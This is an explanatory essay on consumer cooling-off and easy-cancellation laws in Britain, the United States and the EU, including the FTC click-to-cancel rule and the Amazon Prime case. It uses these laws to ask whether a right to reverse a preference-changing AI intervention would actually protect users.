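# Consumer cooling-off rights and easy-cancellation rules as models of reversibility

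## What cooling-off rights are and why they are compared with reversible AI interventions

A cooling-off right lets a consumer undo a purchase within a short period after agreeing to it, without giving a reason. Britain legislated for one in 1964, and the United States followed piece by piece over the next ten years, both chiefly in response to high-pressure selling in people's homes. Newer rules require some sellers of subscriptions to make cancelling as easy as signing up. Both kinds of rule offer a way out of a decision already made. If someone defends a change that an AI system makes in its user by saying the user can always reverse it, they are offering something similar. Consumer law provides about sixty years of experience with how useful such offers are.

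If a householder in the United States buys a $400 vacuum cleaner from a salesman in her home on a Monday, she has until midnight on Thursday to cancel, provided no federal holiday falls in between. This right comes from the Cooling-Off Rule of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. The salesman must leave her two cancellation forms, and the FTC advises buyers to sign one and send it by certified mail as proof of the date. The original text of the rule, in the FTC's *Cooling-Off Period for Door-to-Door Sales* (1972), gives the seller ten business days to refund every payment and return anything she traded in. She must make the vacuum cleaner available in substantially the condition in which it arrived, but if the seller does not collect it within twenty days, she may keep it or throw it away. Both parties are then roughly where they were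 before the sale.

A subscriber in Dublin who buys a month of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, online has 14 days from the purchase to cancel and request a refund without giving a reason. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* limit that refund to the unused part of the month. If a 30-day month costs €30 (a round figure for illustration), a request after ten days returns €20. After the 14 days, he can still cancel at any time through his account settings. He then keeps his access until the month ends and is not charged for the next one, but he gets no refund for the current month. An American who buys the same subscription online has less protection. The FTC rule does not cover sales made entirely online, and OpenAI's *How do I request a refund for my ChatGPT subscription?* describes payments as generally non-refundable, though OpenAI may choose to refund an unused subscription if the customer asks within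 seven days.

Withdrawal and cancellation are legally different, though everyday speech calls both cancelling. A withdrawal right is a legal right to undo a contract within a set time without giving a reason, usually with a refund. The time during which a person can use it is called the cooling-off period, or withdrawal period. Cancellation ends a continuing contract for the future and does not affect what the seller has already supplied and the customer has already paid for. American documents blur the two terms; the form that undoes the vacuum-cleaner sale is titled "Notice of Cancellation". How much withdrawal can undo depends on what was sold. A customer can return a vacuum cleaner but not ten days of conversation with a chatbot, which is presumably why the refund excludes those days.

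A right may also be hard to use. Exit cost is the time, effort, money and embarrassment it takes to withdraw or cancel. The trip to the post office with a certified letter is a mild example. A worse one appeared in Britain within about a year of its first cooling-off law. According to Hansard (1966), the official record of debates in Parliament, an MP complained of book salesmen who posed as market researchers, obtained a signature, and left a receipt without the supplier's address, so the customer had a right to revoke the agreement but didn't know where to send the letter.

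Take-up is the share of people entitled to withdraw or cancel who do so. It tends to be low. *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern, 2014) surveyed American businesses that had to offer a cooling-off period, and they reported that few buyers used it. A low figure is hard to interpret on its own, because some of the people who stay are content with what they bought and others never found the address for cancelling.

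### From the Molony Committee to the FTC rule

The cooling-off period began as a reform of hire-purchase law. Under hire purchase, a customer takes goods home and pays in instalments, while someone else, usually a finance company, owns them until the last payment. Many British households bought cars, furniture and washing machines this way. At the end of 1963, households and other buyers owed £954 million in hire-purchase and similar instalments, according to Hansard (1964). A committee led by the barrister J. T. Molony had begun reviewing consumer protection in 1959 and published its report to the Board of Trade, the ministry responsible for commerce, in July 1962. The committee proposed a 72-hour cooling-off period.

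The committee did not much like its own proposal, which it called "novel and not inherently attractive" in a passage that Sovern quotes. It was bothered that responsible adults would lose the freedom to make a bargain on the spot, and that one party could call off a bargain both had made. These are good objections. A buyer with a withdrawal right cannot fully commit himself today even if he wants to, because the law lets him back out for three days, and the seller has no matching right. The committee overcame its reluctance because it thought the buyers who needed protection were "usually ignorant and credulous" and the sellers "lacking in scruple". This argument is condescending and narrow. It justifies interfering with lopsided bargains but gives no general reason why people should be free to change their minds.

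Parliament limited the cooling-off right to agreements signed at home. In the House of Lords debate recorded in Hansard's *Hire-Purchase (No. 2) Bill*, Lord Lucas of Chilworth asked why a man who signed for a £2,000 car in a showroom should be bound by the agreement when the same man signing at home would have four days to cancel. Lord Drumalbyn, the minister in charge, agreed that shops had glib salesmen too, but he called it "a question of proportion". A general right would disturb an enormous number of ordinary transactions, whereas doorstep selling was a distinct and particularly serious evil. He thought that whether customers should always have a right to change their minds was a question for the law of sale as a whole, to be taken up later.

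As ministers described the bill, a buyer who signed anywhere other than trade premises would receive a copy of the agreement by post. The buyer would then have three days, starting the day after the copy arrived, to cancel by letter and get the deposit back. The copy had to come by post because a salesman who delivered it by hand could more easily trick the buyer. The committee had wanted to make it a crime to ignore these requirements, but the government thought it enough that a seller who ignored them could not enforce the agreement. The Act received Royal Assent on 16 July 1964 and came into operation on 1 January 1965, according to the law article *Hire-Purchase Reformed*.

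Early American cooling-off rights were narrow. The Michigan Legislature's *Home Improvement Finance Act* (1965) covered only instalment contracts for home improvements and gave the buyer until 5 p.m. on the next business day to cancel. The Michigan Legislature (1971) later passed a separate act on sales at the buyer's home. In 1968, Congress passed the Truth in Lending Act, which gave consumers three days to cancel many transactions in which a business takes a security interest in their main home, meaning a claim on the house if the debt goes unpaid. This right did not cover loans to buy or build the home. Sovern explains that the Act still covered many building contractors, because state law automatically gives a contractor who works on a house such a claim.

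The FTC proposed a national rule for doorstep sales in September 1970, when 14 states had cooling-off laws. By the time it published the final text on 26 October 1972, 33 states had them. The FTC traced the idea to the Molony Committee. It delayed setting an effective date because of a lawsuit over whether it had the power to make rules, and the rule took effect on 7 June 1974 (FTC, *Rule Concerning Cooling-Off Period for Sales Made at Homes*, 1995). The FTC's power was still an issue the following year, when Miller (1975), in *The FTC's Door-to-Door Sales Rule*, told Colorado lawyers that the agency was in effect acting as a third legislature alongside Congress and their own state's.

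### What lawmakers thought went wrong at home

The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule Concerning Cooling-Off Period for Sales Made at Homes* (2015) lists the practices the agency had objected to in 1972: tricks to get through the door, high-pressure selling, misdescription of the goods or their price, high prices for poor merchandise, and the nuisance of the visit itself. Most of the testimony behind that list concerned the setting. A shopper can escape a sales pitch by leaving the shop, but a householder would have to leave the salesman in the house. Witnesses described people who signed because they were too polite to ask a guest to go. A salesman could also say that he had taken the trouble to come and that the discount would end if he had to return. Edward Heath, who introduced the British bill in the House of Commons, spoke of the housewife who signs before she can talk it over with anyone,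 but according to Hansard he also thought that a whole family might give in.

Before the internet, buyers at home also had no easy way to compare prices until the salesman had left. One man wrote to the FTC that the day after buying a sewing machine, he found an old advertisement for the same model at exactly half the price he had paid. A cooling-off period gives a buyer like him time to look things up.

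Sovern calls the historical record murky on whether these abuses happened often enough to justify a law. The Wisconsin Attorney General's office counted 670 complaints about doorstep sales among 3,000 complaints of all kinds, a large share. The Michigan Consumer Council counted 68 in 800 and admitted that its sample was not reliable. Complaints are also a poor measure of how many buyers regret a purchase, because many people who feel foolish never complain.

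The FTC was concerned with more than manners and prices. It wrote that a householder who lets a salesman in has agreed to listen to an "almost hypnotic sales pitch", scientifically designed to make him want something he may not need or cannot afford. On this account, the seller creates a new want in addition to exploiting existing ones. A three-day waiting period makes sense as a remedy only if the new want fades in that time.

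Pamaria Rekaiti and Roger Van den Bergh made the assumption explicit in 2000. In their view, which Sovern quotes, a cooling-off period works if, before it ends, the buyer's sense of risk returns to normal and the buyer's "utility function" (economists' term for a person's ranking of what they want) returns to the shape it has without the sales technique. Put more plainly, the buyer regains settled judgment, which is what a person thinks of a purchase once sales pressure has worn off, by the standards they held before it. This can happen quickly. A woman who had signed with a contractor told Denver7, a Colorado television station, that she woke at three o'clock that night and realised she had never checked on the company.

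The assumption has become more important over the years. *Cooling off periods in franchise contracts* (2015) argues that these periods survived because advisers to governments found a new purpose for them, as a remedy for predictable errors in people's decision-making, and not because they solved the problems that led to them. With that purpose, the law relies less on the seller's misconduct and more on the buyer's recovery from such errors.

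### The question for AI

Suppose an AI system offers to raise its user's mood or change what the user wants, for example by making a restless person content with their current job. The provider lets the user undo the change within 14 days. Does that option actually protect the user?

As the Dublin case shows, European subscribers to an AI service already have 14 days to cancel the contract and recover part of the fee. The offer imagined here would have to restore a state of mind, and refund rules don't address whether that is technically possible. Even if a single click could bring back users' old wants at no charge, they would still have to want to click, with their new wants in place.

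Cooling-off rights are harder to apply to a preference-changing intervention, which is a product or treatment that alters what its user wants, including whether they want to stop. After a doorstep sale, the householder's settled judgment returns once the salesman leaves, and they can use it to decide whether to cancel. A preference-changing intervention may keep working for the whole fortnight, so the user would decide on the last day with preferences it has changed. If the restless employee is content by then and lets the deadline pass, that doesn't show whether the contentment was good for them or the intervention merely did what it was built to do.

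## How a statutory withdrawal period works

A law that gives buyers a few days to cancel must specify when the period begins, what the buyer must send to cancel, and who bears the loss if the goods are returned damaged. American and European laws differ on these points. In the United States, the main federal texts are the FTC's Cooling-Off Rule and the Truth in Lending Act's provisions on loans secured by the borrower's home. In the European Union, a single directive covers both doorstep sales and most online shopping.

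### Which sales qualify

The FTC rule covers more than door-to-door sales. The definitions in Lexaris' *16 CFR Part 429*, an online copy of the rule, include any sale that a seller solicits in person and the buyer agrees to away from the seller's place of business. Sales in hotel rooms, fairgrounds, workplaces and dormitory lounges all count, whether or not the buyer invited the seller. The price must be at least $25 in the buyer's home or $130 elsewhere. The FTC had proposed $130 for both, to account for inflation since 1972, but 28 of the 33 commenters opposed this, and in 2015 the agency kept the threshold for homes at $25.

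The rule does not cover sales made entirely by post or telephone. It also exempts some sales where the buyer needs help immediately. A householder who calls a plumber about a burst pipe can waive her three-day right to cancel, but only in a separate statement that describes the emergency in her own handwriting. A washing machine repair is also exempt if she asked the repairer to come, but the rule does cover a tumble dryer he sells her during the visit.

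The Truth in Lending Act grants the right to withdraw, which it calls rescission, in section 1635 of govinfo's *Title 15*, the official text of the statute. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is responsible for the detailed regulation. Its *§ 1026.23 Right of rescission* counts a trailer or houseboat as a home if the borrower lives in it, but does not count a holiday cottage. A borrower who refinances with the same lender can rescind only the part of the loan that is new money. The FTC rule does not apply to transactions covered by this right.

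The European Union's *Directive 2011/83/EU* (2011) gives a withdrawal right to consumers who buy at a distance, typically online or by telephone, and to those who buy in person away from the trader's shop. The right also applies when a consumer signs a contract inside the shop just after a salesperson has stopped them in the street. A 2019 amendment extended the directive to digital services for which people provide personal data instead of paying money. The directive excludes several sectors, including healthcare, gambling and passenger transport.

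Online shoppers get the right to withdraw for a different reason from householders who buy from a salesman at home. BEUC (2016), the federation of European consumer organisations, explains that people who buy at a distance cannot see the goods or judge their value beforehand, so the law lets them test and inspect the goods afterwards. Online shoppers may have felt no pressure to buy, so the European withdrawal period has to serve as time for inspection as well as time to recover from a sales pitch. None of these laws gives a withdrawal period to someone who buys in an ordinary shop, so Lord Lucas's car buyer in the showroom would still be bound at once.

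### Notice and the clock

In the United States, eCFR's *§ 429.1 The Rule* requires a doorstep seller to tell the buyer about the right to cancel, both aloud when the buyer signs and in writing. The seller must provide a copy of the contract in the language used in the sales talk, with a bold statement of the right near the signature line. The contract must come with cancellation forms on which the seller has already filled in their name, their address and the last date for cancelling. To cancel, the buyer can send back the form or any other written notice.

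The contract may not waive the buyer's right to cancel. The Direct Selling Association, a trade body, asked the FTC to let companies substitute their own return policies, which it said were often more generous. The agency refused because, without a federal minimum, a salesman could get the buyer to give up the right during the same high-pressure visit.

Saturday counts as one of the buyer's three business days, according to an FTC leaflet on govinfo, which tells her to have her cancellation notice postmarked before midnight on the third. Truth in Lending counts business days the same way. ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question* (2026) considers Friday 3 July 2026, when many offices closed because Independence Day fell on the Saturday. It says the definition is uniform and includes every calendar day except Sundays and the holidays on the statutory list. The list gives the holiday as 4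 July, so the Friday counted, and a borrower who signed on Thursday 2 July had until midnight on Tuesday 7 July to cancel.

For a loan, the three days start only after the borrower has signed and the lender has given her both the main cost figures and the notice of her right. In the CFPB's example, a borrower who signs on Friday 1 June but gets the notice on Monday 4 June has until Thursday 7 June to rescind, instead of Tuesday 5 June. Every owner whose share of the home is at stake must receive the notice, and any one of them, even a husband who never signed the loan, can rescind for all.

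In the European Union, the withdrawal period is 14 calendar days, and for goods it runs from the day the buyer receives them. If one order comes in several parcels, it runs from the last parcel, but for regular deliveries, such as a monthly box of coffee, it runs from the first. Member states may allow 30 days for sales made during uninvited home visits or on excursions organised by the seller. To withdraw, the buyer can fill in a standard form or make any other unequivocal statement, such as an e-mail. Since 19 June 2026 she can also use a withdrawal function on the website where she bought, as ECC Finland's *Requirement for online stores to offer a statutory withdrawal function* describes. She is in time if she sends the message before the period ends, but it is up to her to prove that she sent it.

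Starting the withdrawal period at delivery makes sense if the buyer needs to inspect the goods. An American buyer may have to decide before the goods arrive, which matters less if she only needs time to reconsider after the salesman leaves. For services, however, the European period starts when the contract is made, even if the service has not begun. Someone who signs up online on 1 May for a weekly cleaner starting on 20 May has until 15 May to withdraw, five days before the first visit.

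A seller who doesn't tell the buyer about the right to cancel faces very different consequences under the three laws. In American door-to-door sales, he commits an unfair and deceptive practice, but the federal rule gives the buyer no extra days to cancel, so she depends on the authorities to act. When the FTC amended the rule in January 2015, Commissioner Julie Brill pointed out that the agency had last used it in a case nearly 15 years earlier. State governments did more. Every state except Washington had its own cooling-off law, and in 2014 Vermont sued a door-to-door meat salesman, alleging among other things that he had not told buyers they could cancel.

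In the United States, a home-loan borrower who never receives the notice of her right to rescind or the required cost figures can rescind for up to three years after signing, unless she sells the home first. A wrong figure can count as a missing one. For example, a lender who understates the finance charge on a new $30,000 loan by more than $150 has generally failed to disclose it. In the European Union, a seller who doesn't tell the buyer about the right to withdraw extends the withdrawal period by 12 months. If the seller provides that information during those months, the buyer has 14 days from receiving it to withdraw.

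These extensions penalise the seller without a prosecution. They probably help the buyer less than they seem to, because someone who heard nothing about the right in the first fortnight may well still not know about it in the eleventh month.

### Holding back the loan

Under Truth in Lending, the lender also may not pay out the loan until the three days are over, and a contractor who is lending the money may not start work or deliver materials. The lender may place the money in escrow with a third party other than the borrower. The CFPB also allows the lender to write the cheque, register its claim on the house and let interest begin to accrue during this time. Even after the deadline, the lender must wait until it is reasonably satisfied that nobody has rescinded, for example by allowing time for a mailed cancellation to arrive.

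Suppose the borrower who signed on 2 July is to receive $30,000 for a new kitchen and has paid $500 for an appraisal of the house. On Monday 6 July she changes her mind and mails the lender a cancellation notice. She owes no interest, and the lender's claim on her house is void. Within 20 calendar days of receiving the notice, the lender must refund the $500, even if the money went to an outside appraiser. Nothing else has to be undone, because she cancelled before work on the kitchen began. An AI provider could copy this order of events by letting users reconsider before a change takes effect.

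A borrower can waive the delay only for a genuine personal financial emergency, and every owner with the right to rescind must sign a dated statement describing the emergency. The regulation bans printed waiver forms, so a lender can't include one with the other papers to be signed. The disadvantage is that all other borrowers have to wait, even those who have no doubts.

In the European Union, by contrast, member states may not stop the parties from carrying out a contract during the withdrawal period, although they may keep older national laws that forbid traders to collect payment immediately after an off-premises sale. The FTC rule also lets a seller deliver goods during the cancellation period, but forbids him to sell the buyer's debt to a finance company before midnight on the fifth business day after the sale, presumably so that a buyer who cancels does not find that she owes the money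 to another firm.

### Unwinding the exchange

Once money and goods have changed hands, there is more to undo. Suppose the lender made the kitchen loan without ever giving the borrower the notice, and she rescinds two years later, after paying $9,000 in instalments. The lender must first return the $9,500 she has paid, including the appraisal fee. She must then return the $30,000 she borrowed, but she has spent it on the kitchen, so she has to find the other $20,500 at once. If a contractor had supplied the cabinets on credit, she could offer their reasonable value instead of returning them, since removing them would be impractical. A court can change the order of these steps. She has the same legal right to rescind as in the first three days, but she may not be able to afford to use it.

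For ordinary goods, the sums are smaller and the European Union rules are more detailed. The seller has 14 days after learning of the withdrawal to refund the price and the cost of standard delivery. A buyer who chose express delivery does not get the extra charge back. The seller may withhold the refund until the goods arrive or the buyer proves they were sent. The buyer has 14 days to send them back and pays the return postage, unless the seller agreed to pay it or failed to warn the buyer about it. Any related contract, such as an extended warranty bought with the goods, ends automatically.

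A buyer may handle the goods as much as she needs to find out what they are and how they work. If she handles them more than that, she owes the seller for any value they lose as a result. Presumably, she could try on a coat at home without owing anything, but would have to pay for any loss in value if she wore it to a wedding. If the seller never told her about the withdrawal right, she owes nothing for lost value, however much she has used the goods. The form that the FTC prescribes is cruder because it sets no partial charge for wear, and an American buyer who fails to make the goods available remains liable for the whole contract.

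Because a service can't be returned, the directive requires a buyer who asked for it to start during the withdrawal period to pay for the share she has received. If a €600 contract covers ten visits from a gardener and she withdraws after three, she pays €180. If the contract price is excessive, the calculation uses the market value of the three visits instead. If the gardener started early without her express request, she pays nothing. OpenAI calculates the refund to its subscriber in Dublin in a similar way. The FTC rule has no such provision, and its cancellation form lets the buyer cancel without penalty or obligation.

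When a customer withdraws from a contract for a digital service, the trader must generally stop using any content she created or supplied, and must let her retrieve it free of charge. Separate data-protection law covers her personal data. The reversal is incomplete, though, because the directive lets the trader keep using content that it has aggregated with other data and could separate only with disproportionate effort.

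### Where the right ends

Some purchases carry no withdrawal right, or the right ends early. Article 16 of the European Union directive lists 13 exceptions, many of them for goods that a seller could not resell or recover. Examples are food that spoils, made-to-measure curtains, heating oil that has mixed with oil already in the tank, and hygiene products whose seal the buyer has broken. The exceptions also cover film and software discs once the buyer has unsealed them, because she could watch the film or copy the program before returning the disc.

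The same reasoning applies to downloads, but the consumer loses the right sooner. If she buys a film to download, she loses it as soon as the trader begins to supply the film, provided she agreed to an immediate start, acknowledged that she would lose the right, and received a confirmation. With services, she can still withdraw after the work has started. If the gardener made nine of the ten visits within the fortnight, his customer could withdraw and pay for those nine. After the tenth visit she would lose the right, provided she had agreed to the early start and acknowledged that she would lose it.

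Some exceptions have little to do with whether the sale could be undone. A hotel could easily release an August booking that a guest regrets in February, but the directive gives the guest no right to withdraw. It also excludes goods whose price moves with the financial markets, because a buyer could otherwise wait a fortnight and withdraw if the price fell. These exceptions protect the seller from carrying a risk without being paid for it. For opened goods, downloads and finished services, however, the main reason for the exception seems to be that the law cannot restore the parties to their earlier position.

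The FTC rule has no list of this kind and no exception for opened packages. The FTC has confirmed that the rule covers perishable food sold at farmers' markets if the price is high enough, though some states, such as New Mexico, exempt perishables from their own laws. The rule doesn't need these exceptions because a buyer who has eaten half of a meat order, for example, can't offer it back in the condition in which it came.

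The EU rule that ends a consumer's right to withdraw from a download deserves some suspicion. Article 25 forbids consumers to waive their rights under the directive, but the exception for downloads lets a consumer's consent and acknowledgement end the right to withdraw. A trader can obtain both at the checkout, when the consumer most wants the film. By contrast, an American borrower who wants a loan early has to describe the emergency in writing. The weakness in the European rule would also affect services that change the user. If a provider changed a user's desires in a single one-hour session, and the session counted as a service under the directive, the 14-day right to withdraw would end within the hour, once the service was fully performed, provided the user had given prior consent and acknowledgement.

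### One sale under both laws

A salesman visits a house on Friday 6 March 2026 and sells the owner a carpet-cleaning machine for 1,200, plus 40 for standard delivery. She pays the 1,240 at once. The amounts are in dollars if the house is in the United States and in euros if it is in an EU country that keeps the 14-day withdrawal period for home visits. The machine arrives on Monday 16 March.

Under the FTC rule, the three business days are Saturday, Monday and Tuesday, so the buyer's right to cancel ends at midnight on Tuesday 10 March, several days before the machine arrives. Under the directive, it lasts until the end of Monday 30 March. Sending the machine back costs €35. The seller has properly informed her of her rights in every row except the last.

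| When and how she withdraws | What she recovers under the FTC rule | What she recovers under the EU directive, after postage |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 10 March, before delivery | $1,240 | €1,240 |
| Wednesday 25 March, after trying the machine on one rug | Nothing | €1,205 |
| Wednesday 25 March, after heavy use that has cut its value by €150 | Nothing | €1,055 |
| Tuesday 1 December, after the seller told her nothing about withdrawal or the cost of returns | Nothing | €1,240 |

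If the American seller receives her letter on Friday 13 March, he has ten business days, until Wednesday 25 March, to refund her. A European seller who receives her e-mail on 25 March has until Wednesday 8 April, or longer if she is slow to send back the machine. The American column shows only federal law, and her state may be more generous. Alaska, for example, gave buyers five days when the FTC reviewed its rule. In the December case, the European buyer has used the machine to clean her carpets for eight and a half months at no charge, and she could have continued until 30 March 2027.

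## How rules on easy cancellation work

A withdrawal right runs out after days or weeks, but a subscription can go on for years. Suppose a man starts a free month of a film service in January, forgets about it, and notices the charges on his bank statement in September. His cooling-off period ended long ago, but he can still cancel and stop the October payment. How quickly he can do that depends on how hard the seller has made it.

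Lawmakers have responded with the principle that leaving should be no harder than joining. They apply it mainly to negative options, which are sales terms that treat a customer's silence as agreement to be charged. The FTC's *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans* (2026) describes four common types. In a prenotification plan, such as a book-of-the-month club, the seller announces each item and sends it unless the member refuses. In a continuity plan, such as bottled-water delivery, the customer agrees at the outset to keep receiving a product or service until they cancel. The other two types are subscriptions that renew automatically when they expire and free trials that turn into paid subscriptions.

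In all four, a customer who does nothing keeps paying, so the seller can profit from making cancellation difficult. The seller also has a strong incentive to make joining quick. The principle uses the second incentive to counter the first by requiring cancellation to be as easy as joining. A regulator therefore does not have to decide in the abstract how many clicks are reasonable.

### Turning the principle into a test

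The most detailed American attempt to define "as easy as joining" was the FTC's *Negative Option Rule* (2024), known as the click-to-cancel rule, which a court later struck down. It required a cancellation method "at least as easy to use" as the method by which the customer had agreed, as quoted in Kelley Drye's *FTC Finalizes "Click to Cancel" Rule*. The method also had to be available through the same medium, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FTC Announces Final Click-to-Cancel Rule for Subscription Services* (2024), so a customer who joined on a website could cancel on a website. Morrison Foerster's *The FTC Issues Final Rule on "Click-to-Cancel" and Negative Option Programs* explains that the seller could not put the cancellation page behind several others or make that customer telephone. Nor could a seller make customers use a chatbot to cancel if they had joined without using one.

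Counting pages and clicks is a rough test, because one click can lead to a long wait. In 2026 the FTC asked companies how long the cancellation process took, including waiting, from when a customer reached the website or first dialled the number. It asked for the average and the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The percentiles matter particularly for telephone lines, where half the callers might get through in two minutes while a quarter hold for an hour.

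Retention offers, which the FTC calls "saves", are the hardest part to regulate. They are the discounts, contract changes or reasons to stay that a seller presents when someone tries to cancel. The FTC's proposed rule of 2023 would have required sellers to ask first whether the customer wanted to hear any. The final rule dropped that requirement, as Steptoe's *FTC Finalizes Click-to-Cancel Rule With Major New Requirements for Recurring Subscriptions* notes, but offers still could not get in the way of simple cancellation. California found a neater solution. Under amendments in force since July 2025, an online seller may show a departing customer a discount only if a prominent "click to cancel" button stays on the screen beside it.

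A customer who clicks to cancel also needs to know whether the cancellation went through. PYMNTS's *FTC Widens Subscription Crackdown With Sweeping Complaint Against Genesis Tech* (2026) describes the FTC's allegations against a network of apps, including a $1.99 charge that grew into $45 a month and a cancel button that led nowhere. Such a button would satisfy a rule that only limits the number of clicks. European laws address this problem by requiring the seller to send a dated acknowledgement.

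### The rule of 2024 and its end

The FTC adopted the click-to-cancel rule in October 2024 by three votes to two, with both Republican commissioners voting against it. The rule covered every kind of negative option in every medium. It required sellers to make cancellation easy, disclose the main terms before taking billing details, and get express consent to the recurring charge. It also banned misrepresentation of any material fact. The ban took effect in January 2025. The other provisions were due to take effect in May, but the FTC postponed them to 14 July.

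On 8 July the Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit struck down the whole rule. The challengers listed in *Custom Communications, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025) included an alarm company, the US Chamber of Commerce, the Michigan Press Association, and trade bodies for cable television and online advertising. They won on procedural grounds. Federal law requires the FTC to publish a preliminary analysis of costs, benefits and alternatives before it adopts a rule with an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more. The FTC had estimated a smaller effect and skipped the analysis. Morgan Lewis' *FTC's Click-to-Cancel Rule Vacated Ahead of Planned July 14 Effective Date* (2025) recounts that an administrative law judge who held hearings on the question found that the effect would exceed the threshold, but the FTC still did not produce the preliminary analysis. It published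 an analysis with the final rule, but the court held that this came too late to repair the omission.

The judges wrote that they "certainly do not endorse" unfair and deceptive practices, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *FTC’s Click-to-Cancel Rule Vacated by Federal Appeals Court* (2025). Support for the rule was also less partisan than the original vote suggests. Republicans led the FTC by the time of the ruling, and they had defended the rule in full before the court, according to Covington's *Eighth Circuit Vacates FTC Negative Option Rule* (2025). The ruling is therefore weak evidence about whether requiring cancellation to be as easy as signing up is good policy, or even whether it is lawful.

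The decision brought back the FTC's 1973 rule, which covers only prenotification plans for goods. A club must tell people before they join how to refuse a selection and whether they have to buy a minimum number. It must also give members at least ten days to refuse each selection. If a member gets less time, the club must credit the returned goods and pay the postage. These rules are sensible for book clubs, but FTC staff estimated in 2024 that only 25 sellers nationwide were subject to them.

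On 11 March 2026 the FTC started again with an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, a request for comments that comes before any draft text. The FTC asked whether to keep the 1973 rule, revive parts of the 2024 one, or do something else, such as educating consumers and businesses. The comment period closed on 13 April. About 100 comments arrived, according to Jones Day's *FTC Revives Click-to-Cancel Rule*, compared with more than 16,000 in the previous round. Any proposal has to pass a White House review, and the FTC would find it hard to skip the economic analysis this time. *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Eighth Circuit Vacatur* (2026), by Gibson Dunn, the law firm that won the case for the industry, suggests that the agency may settle for a narrower rule defining a "simple" way to cancel. The FTC does not appear to have published a proposal since, and has continued to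 sue companies instead.

### Enforcement without the rule

Most of those suits are based on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010, or ROSCA. The Act forbids online sellers to charge people through a negative option unless the sellers disclose the material terms before taking billing details, get express informed consent before charging, and provide "simple mechanisms" to stop the charges. A breach of ROSCA counts as a breach of an FTC rule, so the agency can seek civil penalties and refunds. The court's decision therefore reduced the FTC's power over online subscriptions less than the headlines implied. The FTC lost the 2024 rule's definition of "simple", which ROSCA lacks, and the rule's coverage of subscriptions sold by post, by telephone or at a gym's front desk.

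The largest ROSCA case concerned Amazon Prime, the retailer's membership scheme for fast delivery and films. In a complaint filed in June 2023, the FTC alleged that Amazon had enrolled millions of people without their informed consent and had deliberately made cancelling difficult. A customer could join with one or two clicks. According to the complaint, cancelling took four pages, six clicks and fifteen options, in a process that Amazon staff called "Iliad", after Homer's epic about the long Trojan War. Amazon simplified the process shortly before the FTC sued.

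On 17 September 2025 the judge ruled for the FTC on some of the ROSCA claims, finding that Amazon took billing details before disclosing the terms of membership. The parties settled eight days later, just after the trial had begun. Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion ($1 billion as a civil penalty and $1.5 billion for refunds) and to let members cancel the same way they had joined. It admitted no wrongdoing. The sum is a record, but it covers both hidden enrolment and difficult cancellation, and nobody can say how much of it was for the Iliad cancellation process. Because the case settled, no jury decided whether a six-click cancellation process is "simple".

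The FTC has continued to bring cases since the Eighth Circuit's ruling. It accused NextMed, a subscription seller, of much the same conduct that the vacated rule would have banned, relying instead on section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair and deceptive practices generally. The Genesis Tech complaint followed in the summer of 2026. On 2 October, the FTC and the attorneys general of Utah and Nevada sued a contact-lens retailer, partly over its disclosure of how to cancel automatic refills, according to the law-firm newsletter *Wiley Consumer Protection Download (October 13, 2026)* (2026). Complaints to the agency about negative options have risen from at least 33 a day in late 2020 to more than 90 a day in 2025. This may reflect more subscriptions, worse conduct, or more people who know where to complain.

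For subscribers, the weakness of case-by-case enforcement is that it comes years after the charges. Someone who gave up halfway through Amazon's fifteen options in 2021 had to wait until at least late 2025 for a refund.

### California, New York State and New York City

About 30 states have laws on automatic renewal, and several are stricter than any federal rule in force. California requires businesses to let customers cancel by the method they used to subscribe, and to send them a yearly reminder of the price and how to cancel. Colorado requires an online method that ends a renewal immediately. Georgia requires businesses to supply a draft e-mail for the customer to send, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *No, Stop, Cancel, Unsubscribe*.

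New York State also requires cancellation to be as easy as signing up and possible through the same medium. This could mean that a customer who signed up in person has to return to cancel, but the state lets the business offer that customer either an online method or a telephone number. New York City's rule is stricter. Since it took effect on 1 October 2026, as TechSpot's *New York City's click-to-cancel rule takes effect* (2026) reports, businesses have had to give these customers an online route, such as e-mail. Loeb & Loeb's *NYC's New Click-to-Cancel Rule* notes that a telephone number alone no longer suffices. The city also lists some unreasonable barriers, such as hanging up on a caller who wants to cancel or misrepresenting the consequences of cancelling.

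The city's remedy fits the harm better than a general fine would. Suppose a New Yorker pays $15 on the tenth of every month and first tries to cancel on 3 November, but the company hangs up on him. He tries again on 1 April and succeeds. The city can order the company to repay the five charges since his first attempt, or $75. It can also impose a civil penalty of $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for each one after that. Penalties accrue per person, so a company that treated a hundred subscribers this way could owe $344,575 on top of the refunds. A subscriber cannot sue under the rule. He has to complain to the city's consumer department, which may not take up the case.

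His refund also depends on whether he tried to cancel. If he had simply not noticed the charges between November and April, he would get nothing under the rule.

### Buttons in Europe

Germany implements equal ease through rules on website design. Since 1 July 2022, section 312k of its Civil Code has required most businesses that sell continuing contracts to consumers online to keep a permanent "cancel contracts here" button on their websites. The button leads to a page where customers identify themselves and the contract and say when it should end. They have to give a reason only if they want to end the contract early for cause. A second button, "cancel now", sends the request. The business must then immediately confirm electronically what it received, when it received it, and when the contract will end.

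The German button goes beyond the same-medium test because it must be there for any contract that the business offers on its website, even if the customer signed on paper. If the button is missing, section 312k lets the customer end the contract at any time without notice, so a gym that leaves it out risks losing the fees for the remaining months of a year's membership. This is a clever sanction because no official has to sue, but it depends on customers knowing about it, and those who can't find the button may not.

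Since 19 June 2026, European Union law has required a withdrawal function that looks similar but serves the 14-day right to undo a purchase. The seller can remove it once that period is over. Directive 2023/2673, which was mainly about financial services sold at a distance, added it for contracts made through a website or app. The subscriber in Dublin who buys a month of ChatGPT and changes his mind on the tenth day would use it as follows.

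1. He looks for a function labelled "withdraw from contract here" or something equally clear. The seller must display it prominently and keep it available for the whole withdrawal period.
2. He gives or confirms his name, the details that identify the contract, and an e-mail address or other electronic means of reaching him.
3. He presses a second control, labelled "confirm withdrawal" or the like.
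4. The seller sends him, without undue delay, an acknowledgement that he can keep, with the content of his statement and the date and time he submitted it.

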